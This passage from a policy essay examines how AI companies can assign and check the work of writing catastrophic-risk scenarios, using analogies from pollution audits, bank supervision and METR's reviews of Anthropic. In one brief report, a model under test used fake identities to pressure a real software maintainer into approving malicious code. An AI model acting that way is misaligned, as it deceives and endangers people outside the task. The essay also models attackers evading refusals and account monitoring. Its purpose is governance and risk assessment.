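- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

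The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. About 29% of readings were false in this way under the old system, which implies roughly 6% under the new one. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character. Plants in the new system also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

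The random assignment of plants makes this evidence far stronger than the correlations from banks' risk functions. But the changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved without back-checks. The plants also had a regulator that could fine them or shut them down, and honest readings might have changed very little without that power.

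### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

METR takes no fee from Anthropic, only free use of its models, so it avoids the most obvious conflict in Gujarat, where an auditor who reported high readings would have expected to lose a client. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and an AI evaluator who writes a harsh review might lose the only chance to see a model before its release. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

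METR's public criticism of Anthropic is a reason not to assume that every evaluator picked by a company behaves like the old auditors. But a company can learn from experience which evaluators are lenient and pick those. Letting companies choose may do more harm by shutting out strict evaluators than by leading evaluators to change their findings.

An AI version of the Gujarat system could start with a levy on developers, paid into a pool that no single company controls. A regulator would draw an evaluator from an approved list and pay it a fixed fee. A second evaluator would repeat a fifth of the tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

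The regulator would have few evaluators to choose from. If only five organisations could do the work and two had ties to the company, three would be left. Rotating evaluators would also lose knowledge, since METR's earlier reviews presumably made it easier to spot quickly what was odd about a later report.

Back-checks are harder, because some steps in a catastrophic scenario can't be measured. A second engineer can remeasure the soot from a chimney, and a second evaluator can repeat a test of whether an alarm catches someone copying a dummy file. But nobody can measure the chance that a grid operator fails to restore power quickly after an attack that has never happened. For that step, the most a regulator can do is get two independent estimates and find out why they differ.

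### The EU rule and its exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to evaluate their own models and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. The outside evaluators must have expertise in the risk and maintain suitable information security, and the company must give them enough access, information and time.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

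Both exceptions seem sensible. Repeating months of work for a slightly smaller version of an existing model would be wasteful, and there are few qualified evaluators. But the company makes the first judgement about similarity, and it could fail to find an evaluator because it offered poor terms. As a check, the company has to explain in its report to the AI Office which evaluator it chose and why, or why it had none.

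The rule also lets the company choose its evaluator, as the old system did in Gujarat. It covers evaluations of models, so a signatory could satisfy it without any outsider reading the stolen-weights scenario. Evaluators might confirm that the model can break into a grid's control systems, while no outsider checks whether an employee could steal the weights. The AI Act gives the Commission a stronger option by letting it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

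### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only in certain cases, mainly when the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The reviewers are supposed to see the report with few or no redactions. Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access".

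*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

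These terms are clearly better than those METR had earlier in the autumn. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

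| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto it |
| Research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public |
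| Embedded team, announced in October | Offices, laptops and internal tools | Can redact narrow categories; no veto |

The new terms may not have stopped Anthropic from removing the evidence it cut in November, because some estimates of algorithmic progress might well count as details of model architectures. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a future chief executive could end it, and METR would have to decide whether to keep quiet about a bad redaction to remain part of it.

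Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose business if a review goes badly. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell services based on Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

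The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies without giving the companies a choice, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The appeal for scenario analysis is that an evaluator who found an untested alarm would work for a government that could make the company fix it.

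Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. But in 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found a culture of deference to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. Some interviewees thought that examiners based in a bank soon adopted its point of view. Moving examiners between AI companies every year or two would help, though they would know each company less well. Having someone at the examiners' headquarters write part of the assessment would also help.

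### The drawbacks of outside ownership

Even a well-placed outsider sees less than the staff do. Bowman's team gathered information from hundreds of people for its sabotage assessment, while METR interviewed about 15 people in eleven weeks. METR was answering a narrower question, but an outside writer who interviewed 15 people could easily miss the file-permission problem that Bowman's team found.

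Sharing a scenario with outsiders also gives attackers more places to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. It believes they got nothing sensitive. But a thief who obtained a full stolen-weights scenario would learn which alarm nobody has tested. If four outside organisations each held a copy and each had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 3.9%. This is a reason to give an outsider only one step of the scenario at a time, and to let reviewers read the full scenario only on the company's premises.

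External tests can also affect real people. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

If a government writes one scenario for every company, they all prepare for the same disaster. In February 2023 the Fed published its main stress-test scenario for banks, a severe recession in which interest rates fell to almost zero. A month later Silicon Valley Bank failed because rates had risen. The bank wasn't part of that year's test, but the main scenario wouldn't have helped it prepare for rising rates. Similarly, if a regulator asked every AI company about foreign hackers, the companies might build excellent defences against hackers but write no scenarios about threats from their own employees.

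Companies also learn what the examiner wants. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that a bank's projected losses in one year's test closely tracked its projected losses in the next, even though the scenarios changed. A predictable test gives managers little reason to look for new dangers. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture" in which banks would copy the Fed's methods and so share its mistakes.

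Managers may stop thinking for themselves when the government supplies a scenario, and this is the hardest drawback to measure. If the government's scenario has a two-week blackout caused by outside thieves, a head of security can prepare for exactly that and think the work is done. UK regulators limit this problem by requiring banks to run their own reverse stress tests, even though the Bank of England also sets a common scenario. An AI regulator could likewise require each company to develop its own scenario, and collect these before releasing the government's. A company whose scenario was much milder than the government's, or that had never considered the same route to catastrophe, would then have to explain why.

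## Assigning the jobs in one company and checking for softening

None of the five candidates can do all seven jobs well, so a company has to divide the jobs among them. The company in this example and its figures are invented. It has about 900 staff, a risk function of twelve people, a small internal audit team, and a board safety committee of three outside directors. It works on about twelve catastrophic scenarios a year.

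### Who does what

In this design the risk function leads the work.

| Job | Holder | Who stays out | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Board safety committee, advised by the head of risk | Executives can propose a scenario but can't veto one | Dated list of every scenario anyone proposed, and what became of it |
| Supplying facts | The engineers who built or run the safeguard | Nobody, but these engineers don't decide which facts matter | Written answers, with the logs behind them |
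| Writing | One risk analyst | Product and research staff; the estimators | Every draft |
| Estimating | The product team, a second risk analyst and an outside reviewer, separately | The writer | Sealed figures for each step, with ranges and reasons |
| Challenging | A researcher from an unrelated project, a former grid operator and an outside security specialist | The writer, the estimators and anyone whose safeguard is in question | Objections and the written replies |
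| Approving | Board safety committee | The executives who decide on the release | Signed decision, with any dissent |
| Auditing | Internal audit | Anyone who held another job in the past 12 months | Audit findings and the company's response |

The committee approves the scenario, but the chief executive still decides whether to release the model. An executive who wants to release it therefore has to argue openly against an approved scenario.

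The weak point is the head of risk, who manages both the writer and one of the estimators and could pressure both, so two of the three estimates come from elsewhere. In *Operational risk* (2026), the Basel Committee asks a bank's second line to form its own view of the main risks and to keep evidence that it challenged the business. Here the risk function wrote the scenario, so the more important evidence is the challengers' objections to the risk function.

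Other designs are defensible, and two of them come at the end of this section.

### Three estimates of one scenario

The committee asks for a power-grid scenario in which nobody steals anything. The attackers open accounts under false names, get around the model's refusals, use the model to break into a grid's control systems, and cut off power for two weeks. The main safeguard is account monitoring, which flags suspicious use so that staff can ban the account.

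The product team estimates the yearly likelihood at 0.2%, the risk function estimates 1%, and the outside reviewer estimates 2%. The committee decided earlier that the company must act on any yearly likelihood above 0.3%.

The average is about 1.07%, which looks like mild support for the risk function but doesn't show how much the estimators disagree. One estimate is below the limit and another is nearly seven times the limit. If all three estimators had said 1.07%, the average would be the same, but the directors would know that everyone wanted the company to act.

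The result also depends on the kind of average. Multiplying the three figures and taking the cube root gives the geometric mean, 0.74%. If the product team cut its figure tenfold, the geometric mean would fall to 0.34%, barely above the limit. The ordinary average is less sensitive to low figures but more sensitive to high ones. An outside reviewer who said 10% would raise it to 3.7%.

Jackson and colleagues observe that work on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves this kind of uncertainty implicit in narrative discussion or a range of scenarios. The committee would learn more from the estimates for each step.

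| Step | Product team | Risk function | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries this in a given year | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Monitoring fails to stop it | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| The model gets it into the control systems | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The operator fails to restore power quickly | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Whole chain | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |

Real estimators would probably disagree about every row. The secretary can find the row that matters most by putting the outside reviewer's figures into the product team's chain one at a time. Here, monitoring accounts for nearly all the disagreement, because its higher failure rate raises the product team's estimate from 0.2% to 1.6%, while the higher rate of attempts raises it only to 0.25%.

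The product team based its 10% on test cases written by the designers of the monitoring system. The risk function assumed that attackers would learn from each ban and come back. The outside reviewer gave the safeguard little credit because nobody independent had tried to beat it.

Using the product team's other figures, the directors can also work out that the scenario stays below 0.3% only if monitoring misses fewer than 15% of attackers. Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and a miss rate above 15% is one of them.

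So the committee's paper should fit on one page and give the three estimates, who made them, the step where they differ, the 15% figure, a date for testing that figure, and what the company will do in the meantime. Here, the company withholds a planned tool for industrial software from new customers until the test is over.

### Testing the monitoring

The committee hires a security firm to make 20 attempts over three weeks, each from a new account. The monitoring staff know that a test is coming this quarter but not when. They miss seven of the 20.

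If the product team's 10% were right, seven or more misses would happen in about one test in 420. Seven or fewer would be far rarer if the outside reviewer's 80% were right. The best single estimate is now 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 59%. The risk function's guess was the closest to it. Combined with the first two estimators' other figures, the new estimate puts the whole chain at about 0.7% a year, with an interval of 0.3% to 1.2%.

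The result is probably a little optimistic, because hired testers have three weeks and real attackers may have a year. The product team can still use it to fix problems. Suppose the testers spread their work across several accounts in five of the seven successful attempts. The team can teach the system to link accounts, then ask for another test with new methods. If the system caught all 20 attempts in that test, that would be decent evidence that the miss rate had fallen below 15%, since a system with a 15% miss rate would catch all 20 only about 4% of the time.

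Assumptions about safeguards change real estimates by similar amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against jailbreaking and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. A reader who saw only the 0.4% would not know that the two safeguards had cut the estimate by about two-thirds.

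The same study shows the value of running a test when one is possible. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting exam until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

Test results may also bring estimators closer together. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute reports that the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after respondents saw the results of a randomised trial and each other's forecasts. Because they saw both, some of them may simply have moved towards the group. The invented company avoids this by showing estimators the test result and collecting their new figures before it reveals anyone else's.

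No test can show how quickly the grid operator would recover, so the company has to question experts carefully about that step. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a best guess and a confidence interval, and experienced forecasters then probe their reasons. The method saves effort by skipping quantities that have little room to change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident records, while sophisticated modern biological attacks have almost no history, so training in estimation and a structured way to air disagreement are more important for biological risks. The grid scenario falls somewhere between the two, because there are many records of break-ins but very few of long blackouts.

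### What banks know about biased workshops

Banks usually write their scenarios in workshops, and their supervisors have published a fair amount about what goes wrong there. BIS's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* covers 42 banks in 2008, 90% of which used workshops. Only a third explicitly dealt with motivational bias, in which the person making an estimate has an interest in the result. Overconfidence was the bias banks addressed most often, at 40%. Supervisors also found that banks didn't always keep complete records of how they reached their estimates.

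Partition dependence is one of the less familiar biases. People dividing a probability among several categories tend to start by sharing it out equally, so whoever designs the form influences the answer. If a form asks who is most likely to steal a model and offers criminals, rival companies, foreign governments and employees, the probability assigned to employees will tend towards a quarter. If it offers only outsiders and employees, that probability will tend towards a half. Splitting outsiders into more categories would therefore soften a scenario about insiders without anyone arguing for a lower figure. Only 26% of the banks addressed partition dependence.

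*Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), issued by US regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS), sets out remedies. It calls for carefully structured questions, a range of possible frequencies and losses, written reasons for each estimate and a robust independent challenge. It also calls for banks to review past workshops and improve on them. For the monitoring step, the invented company could ask "Out of 20 serious attempts, how many would get through?", then ask for the highest and lowest plausible answers, before mentioning anybody's figure.

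ORX's *2024 Scenario Process Maturity Matrix* (2024), a self-assessment form from a banking industry body, suggests what banks now aim for. Its advanced level includes detailed minutes, approvals that an auditor can trace, and clearly separate workshops for the scenario's story and its numbers.

*Industrialising the challenge process*, a Risk.net article, reports that most institutions leave challenging scenarios to the teams that validate models, who tend to look at technical matters such as missing data. A few use panels of experts who had no part in designing the scenario. The invented company also uses such panels, because a validator could confirm that the product team had multiplied its four figures correctly without ever asking whether monitoring works.

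All this describes what banks and supervisors consider good practice. That is weaker evidence than a study of whether it makes scenarios more accurate.

### The log of changes

The company keeps every draft, and only the writer can edit the text. Anyone else who wants a change has to ask the writer, who logs every request, even one made in casual conversation. Part of the log for the grid scenario might look like this.

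| Week | Request | Who asked | Reason and evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Include hijacked accounts of long-standing customers | Engineer on the monitoring team | The system is more lenient with them; current settings attached | Accepted |
| 6 | Shorten the blackout from two weeks to five days | Head of product | "More realistic"; no evidence | Refused |
| 14 | Lower the risk function's miss rate from 50% to 35% | Second risk analyst | Results of the 20 staged attempts | Accepted; its estimate falls from 1% to 0.7% |

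The refused request is as useful as the other two, because if the head of product makes the same request about four scenarios, an auditor will want to know why.

The EU Code has a similar requirement, but it applies too late to catch most softening. Under Measure 7.6, an updated model report must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and an account of how and why the report changed. The changelog doesn't have to name who asked for a change. It also covers only updates to the report, and most softening would happen in drafts that nobody outside the company receives. Measure 10.1 comes closer because it requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. They must also keep some technical documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and the invented company keeps its drafts for as long.

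The Basel Committee's traditional controls for banks include a policy that staff spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties. The same policy would help here because whoever covers for the writer may notice requests that were never logged.

### Eight out of nine changes

By the end of the year, nine of the company's 12 scenarios have changed in likelihood or severity between the first draft and approval, and eight of those nine have become milder.

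If each of the nine changes were equally likely to go either way, there would be 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. Nine of those contain exactly eight milder changes, and one contains nine. So eight or more milder changes would happen 10 times in 512, or about 2% of the time.

That is unusual enough to justify an inquiry, but it doesn't show that anyone softened anything. The calculation rests on a weak assumption that honest edits are equally likely to make a draft milder or more severe. Writers may deliberately start with the most severe version they can defend, so that challengers have something to cut. If honest editing makes 70% of changed drafts milder, at least eight out of nine would become milder about 20% of the time.

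The changes may also share a cause. Suppose five of the eight milder scenarios relied on the same safeguard, and a new test showed that it worked better than expected. Those five changes would then count as one, leaving five separate changes, four of them milder. At least four out of five would be milder by chance about 19% of the time.

Frequent checking also creates false alarms. A company that ran this test every quarter, with nine changes each time, would see a result this lopsided in about one year out of 13 even if its changes were as random as coin tosses.

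Internal audit should therefore start with the log. The eight changes look innocent if the log cites evidence for each one that predates the request. They look worse if most of the requests came from one executive, arrived in the two weeks before a launch, or were justified with reasons like "more realistic". The auditors should also check the size of each change, because a tenfold cut and a trivial one each add one to the count.

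Once writers know about this check, they can evade it by softening the first draft, so the company also needs checks that don't rely on that draft.

### Checks that don't depend on the first draft

The company can compare its estimates with outsiders' across the year. A fivefold gap on one scenario may only reflect an honest disagreement, but a product team that gave the lowest estimate on 11 of 12 scenarios would be harder to explain that way.

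The outsiders have to make their estimates before they see the company's figures. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI gave certain kinds of help. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the report and reached similar medians. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the report already contained an estimate and people tend to stay close to the first figure they see.

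The company can also finish some scenarios before anyone has set a launch date. It could choose six of the 12 at random and complete those first. If the other six, finished after the date was set, came out much milder, that would be reason to suspect that the launch date had influenced them. A small difference would mean little with so few scenarios. Choosing at random makes it less likely that the later scenarios are milder only because their subjects are less dangerous.

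Finally, somebody has to look for scenarios that disappeared, because dropping a scenario is the most complete way to soften it. The committee's list has 15 commissioned scenarios, but the company approved only 12. One lapsed because the model lost the tool the scenario depended on, another was merged with a similar scenario, and nobody can explain why the third is missing. The count of eight out of nine leaves out all three.

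ORX expects banks at its advanced level to archive retired scenarios with the evidence for retiring them. It sensibly accepts merging as a reason, but merging a two-week blackout with a two-day one can remove the longer scenario. Under the matrix, the risk's owners or management also approve the retirement before reporting it to a committee. In the invented company, the head of product could then approve retiring a scenario about the product, so the committee makes that decision instead.

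### Pay and promotion

The pay rules for risk staff should cover everyone who writes, estimates or challenges scenarios. Those rules bar bonuses tied to launches or revenue and replace some shares with cash. Nobody's bonus should depend on how many severe scenarios they produce, either. People who already hold a lot of shares can still supply facts, but they are a poor choice to make the final estimates.

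The board committee sets the head of risk's pay, and the head of risk sets the writers' pay. Executives who run launches can comment on whether a writer got the facts right, but they have no vote on the writer's rating or promotion. The risk function also needs jobs as senior and well paid as those in research, to avoid the promotion problem at HBOS. Nobody who assesses a product should be able to join the team that makes it for a year afterward.

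Estimators can earn credit for accuracy on the steps that somebody later tests. If an analyst gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities that are later measured, the true values should fall inside about 18 of them. An analyst whose ranges capture only 11 is overconfident, whether the missed estimates were too mild or too severe. Managers should wait until there are enough results to judge, because punishing one bad estimate teaches people to give useless ranges like 1% to 99%.

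Challengers are harder to reward. If their pay depends on how many changes they force, they will object to trivial details. The auditors could instead review a sample of objections each year and check whether the challengers raised the important ones. The company could also defer part of everyone's bonus for two years and cancel that part for anyone who kept a change out of the log.

The outside reviewer gets a fixed fee under a contract of several years that only the committee can end.

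### What it costs

A scenario with a test like this one might take 60 working days of staff time: 20 for the writer, 10 for the engineers who supply facts, 6 for the estimators, 6 for the challengers, 15 for the test, and 3 for records and approval. Twelve such scenarios would take 720 days, or the work of just over three full-time people for a year. A company of 900 can staff that, though the engineers are often the hardest to spare.

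Much of the work needn't happen every year. ORX considers a process immature if it holds a workshop for every update. In the BIS survey, banks most often reopened a scenario early after a major reorganisation, a large loss or the launch of a new product. An AI company could also reopen a scenario early after a big jump in a model's capabilities, and otherwise revise only the steps that have changed.

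The test took three weeks, and repairs and a second test might take another six. This work delays a launch only if the company starts late, which is another reason to finish some scenarios early.

At least a dozen people besides the engineers will see some of the scenario, and most of them don't need the dangerous details. The company can tell the directors that seven of 20 attempts got through without telling them how, and it can limit the full test report to the security team and one auditor.

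The arrangement will also cause arguments. The product team may say that the testers used methods no real attacker would try, and it may be right. The company allows two rounds of written argument. The writer then decides the final wording, and the objection goes to the committee with the text. Engineers may stop offering corrections if each one goes on record under their name. The company should make clear that a correction with evidence counts in their favour, and auditors shouldn't treat a long list of requested corrections as a sign of guilt.

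### Two other designs

Three full-time people would be 8% of the staff at a firm of 40. Such a firm might write three scenarios a year and divide the jobs as in the middle column below. A larger company worried about its own blind spots might prefer the design in the right column, in which an outside reviewer writes some of the scenarios.

| Job | Firm of 40 people | Larger firm, for the outsider's scenarios |
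|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | One outside director | Board committee |
| Supplying facts | Whoever built the safeguard | Engineers, through the risk function |
| Writing | The firm's lawyer, with an engineer's help | The outside reviewer, for three scenarios in 12 |
| Estimating | Two engineers from different projects, separately | The product team and a second outside specialist |
| Challenging | An outside expert, for a few days | The risk function |
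| Approving | The same outside director | Board committee |
| Auditing | An outside firm, once a year | Internal audit |

The small firm's design has some support from banking. The Basel Committee accepts that small banks can get independence without a full risk department by separating duties and having someone independent review the work. It also warns that one person with conflicting duties can hide errors unless a second person must also act. The small firm could apply this by requiring the director's signature for any change that makes a scenario milder.

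This arrangement has three weaknesses: the lawyer depends on the engineer for everything technical, both estimators probably own shares, and all 40 people know the launch date. The outside expert matters most here and should be the last person the firm cuts to save money.

In the larger firm, the outside reviewer can write about subjects the risk function would rather avoid, including the risk function itself. The committee should draw the reviewer's three topics by lot from its full list, because executives would otherwise steer the reviewer towards harmless ones. The company can comment on the reviewer's three scenarios but can't edit them. They serve as a comparison for the nine that staff write.

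The outsider can't also review those three scenarios, so the company has to hire a second outsider. It should check both against the EU Code's definition of an independent external party, which rules out anyone who depends on the company for money, operations or management. A small consultancy that gets half its income from the company would not qualify. The engineers should also be able to add facts, including ones that make the scenario worse, before the estimators start.
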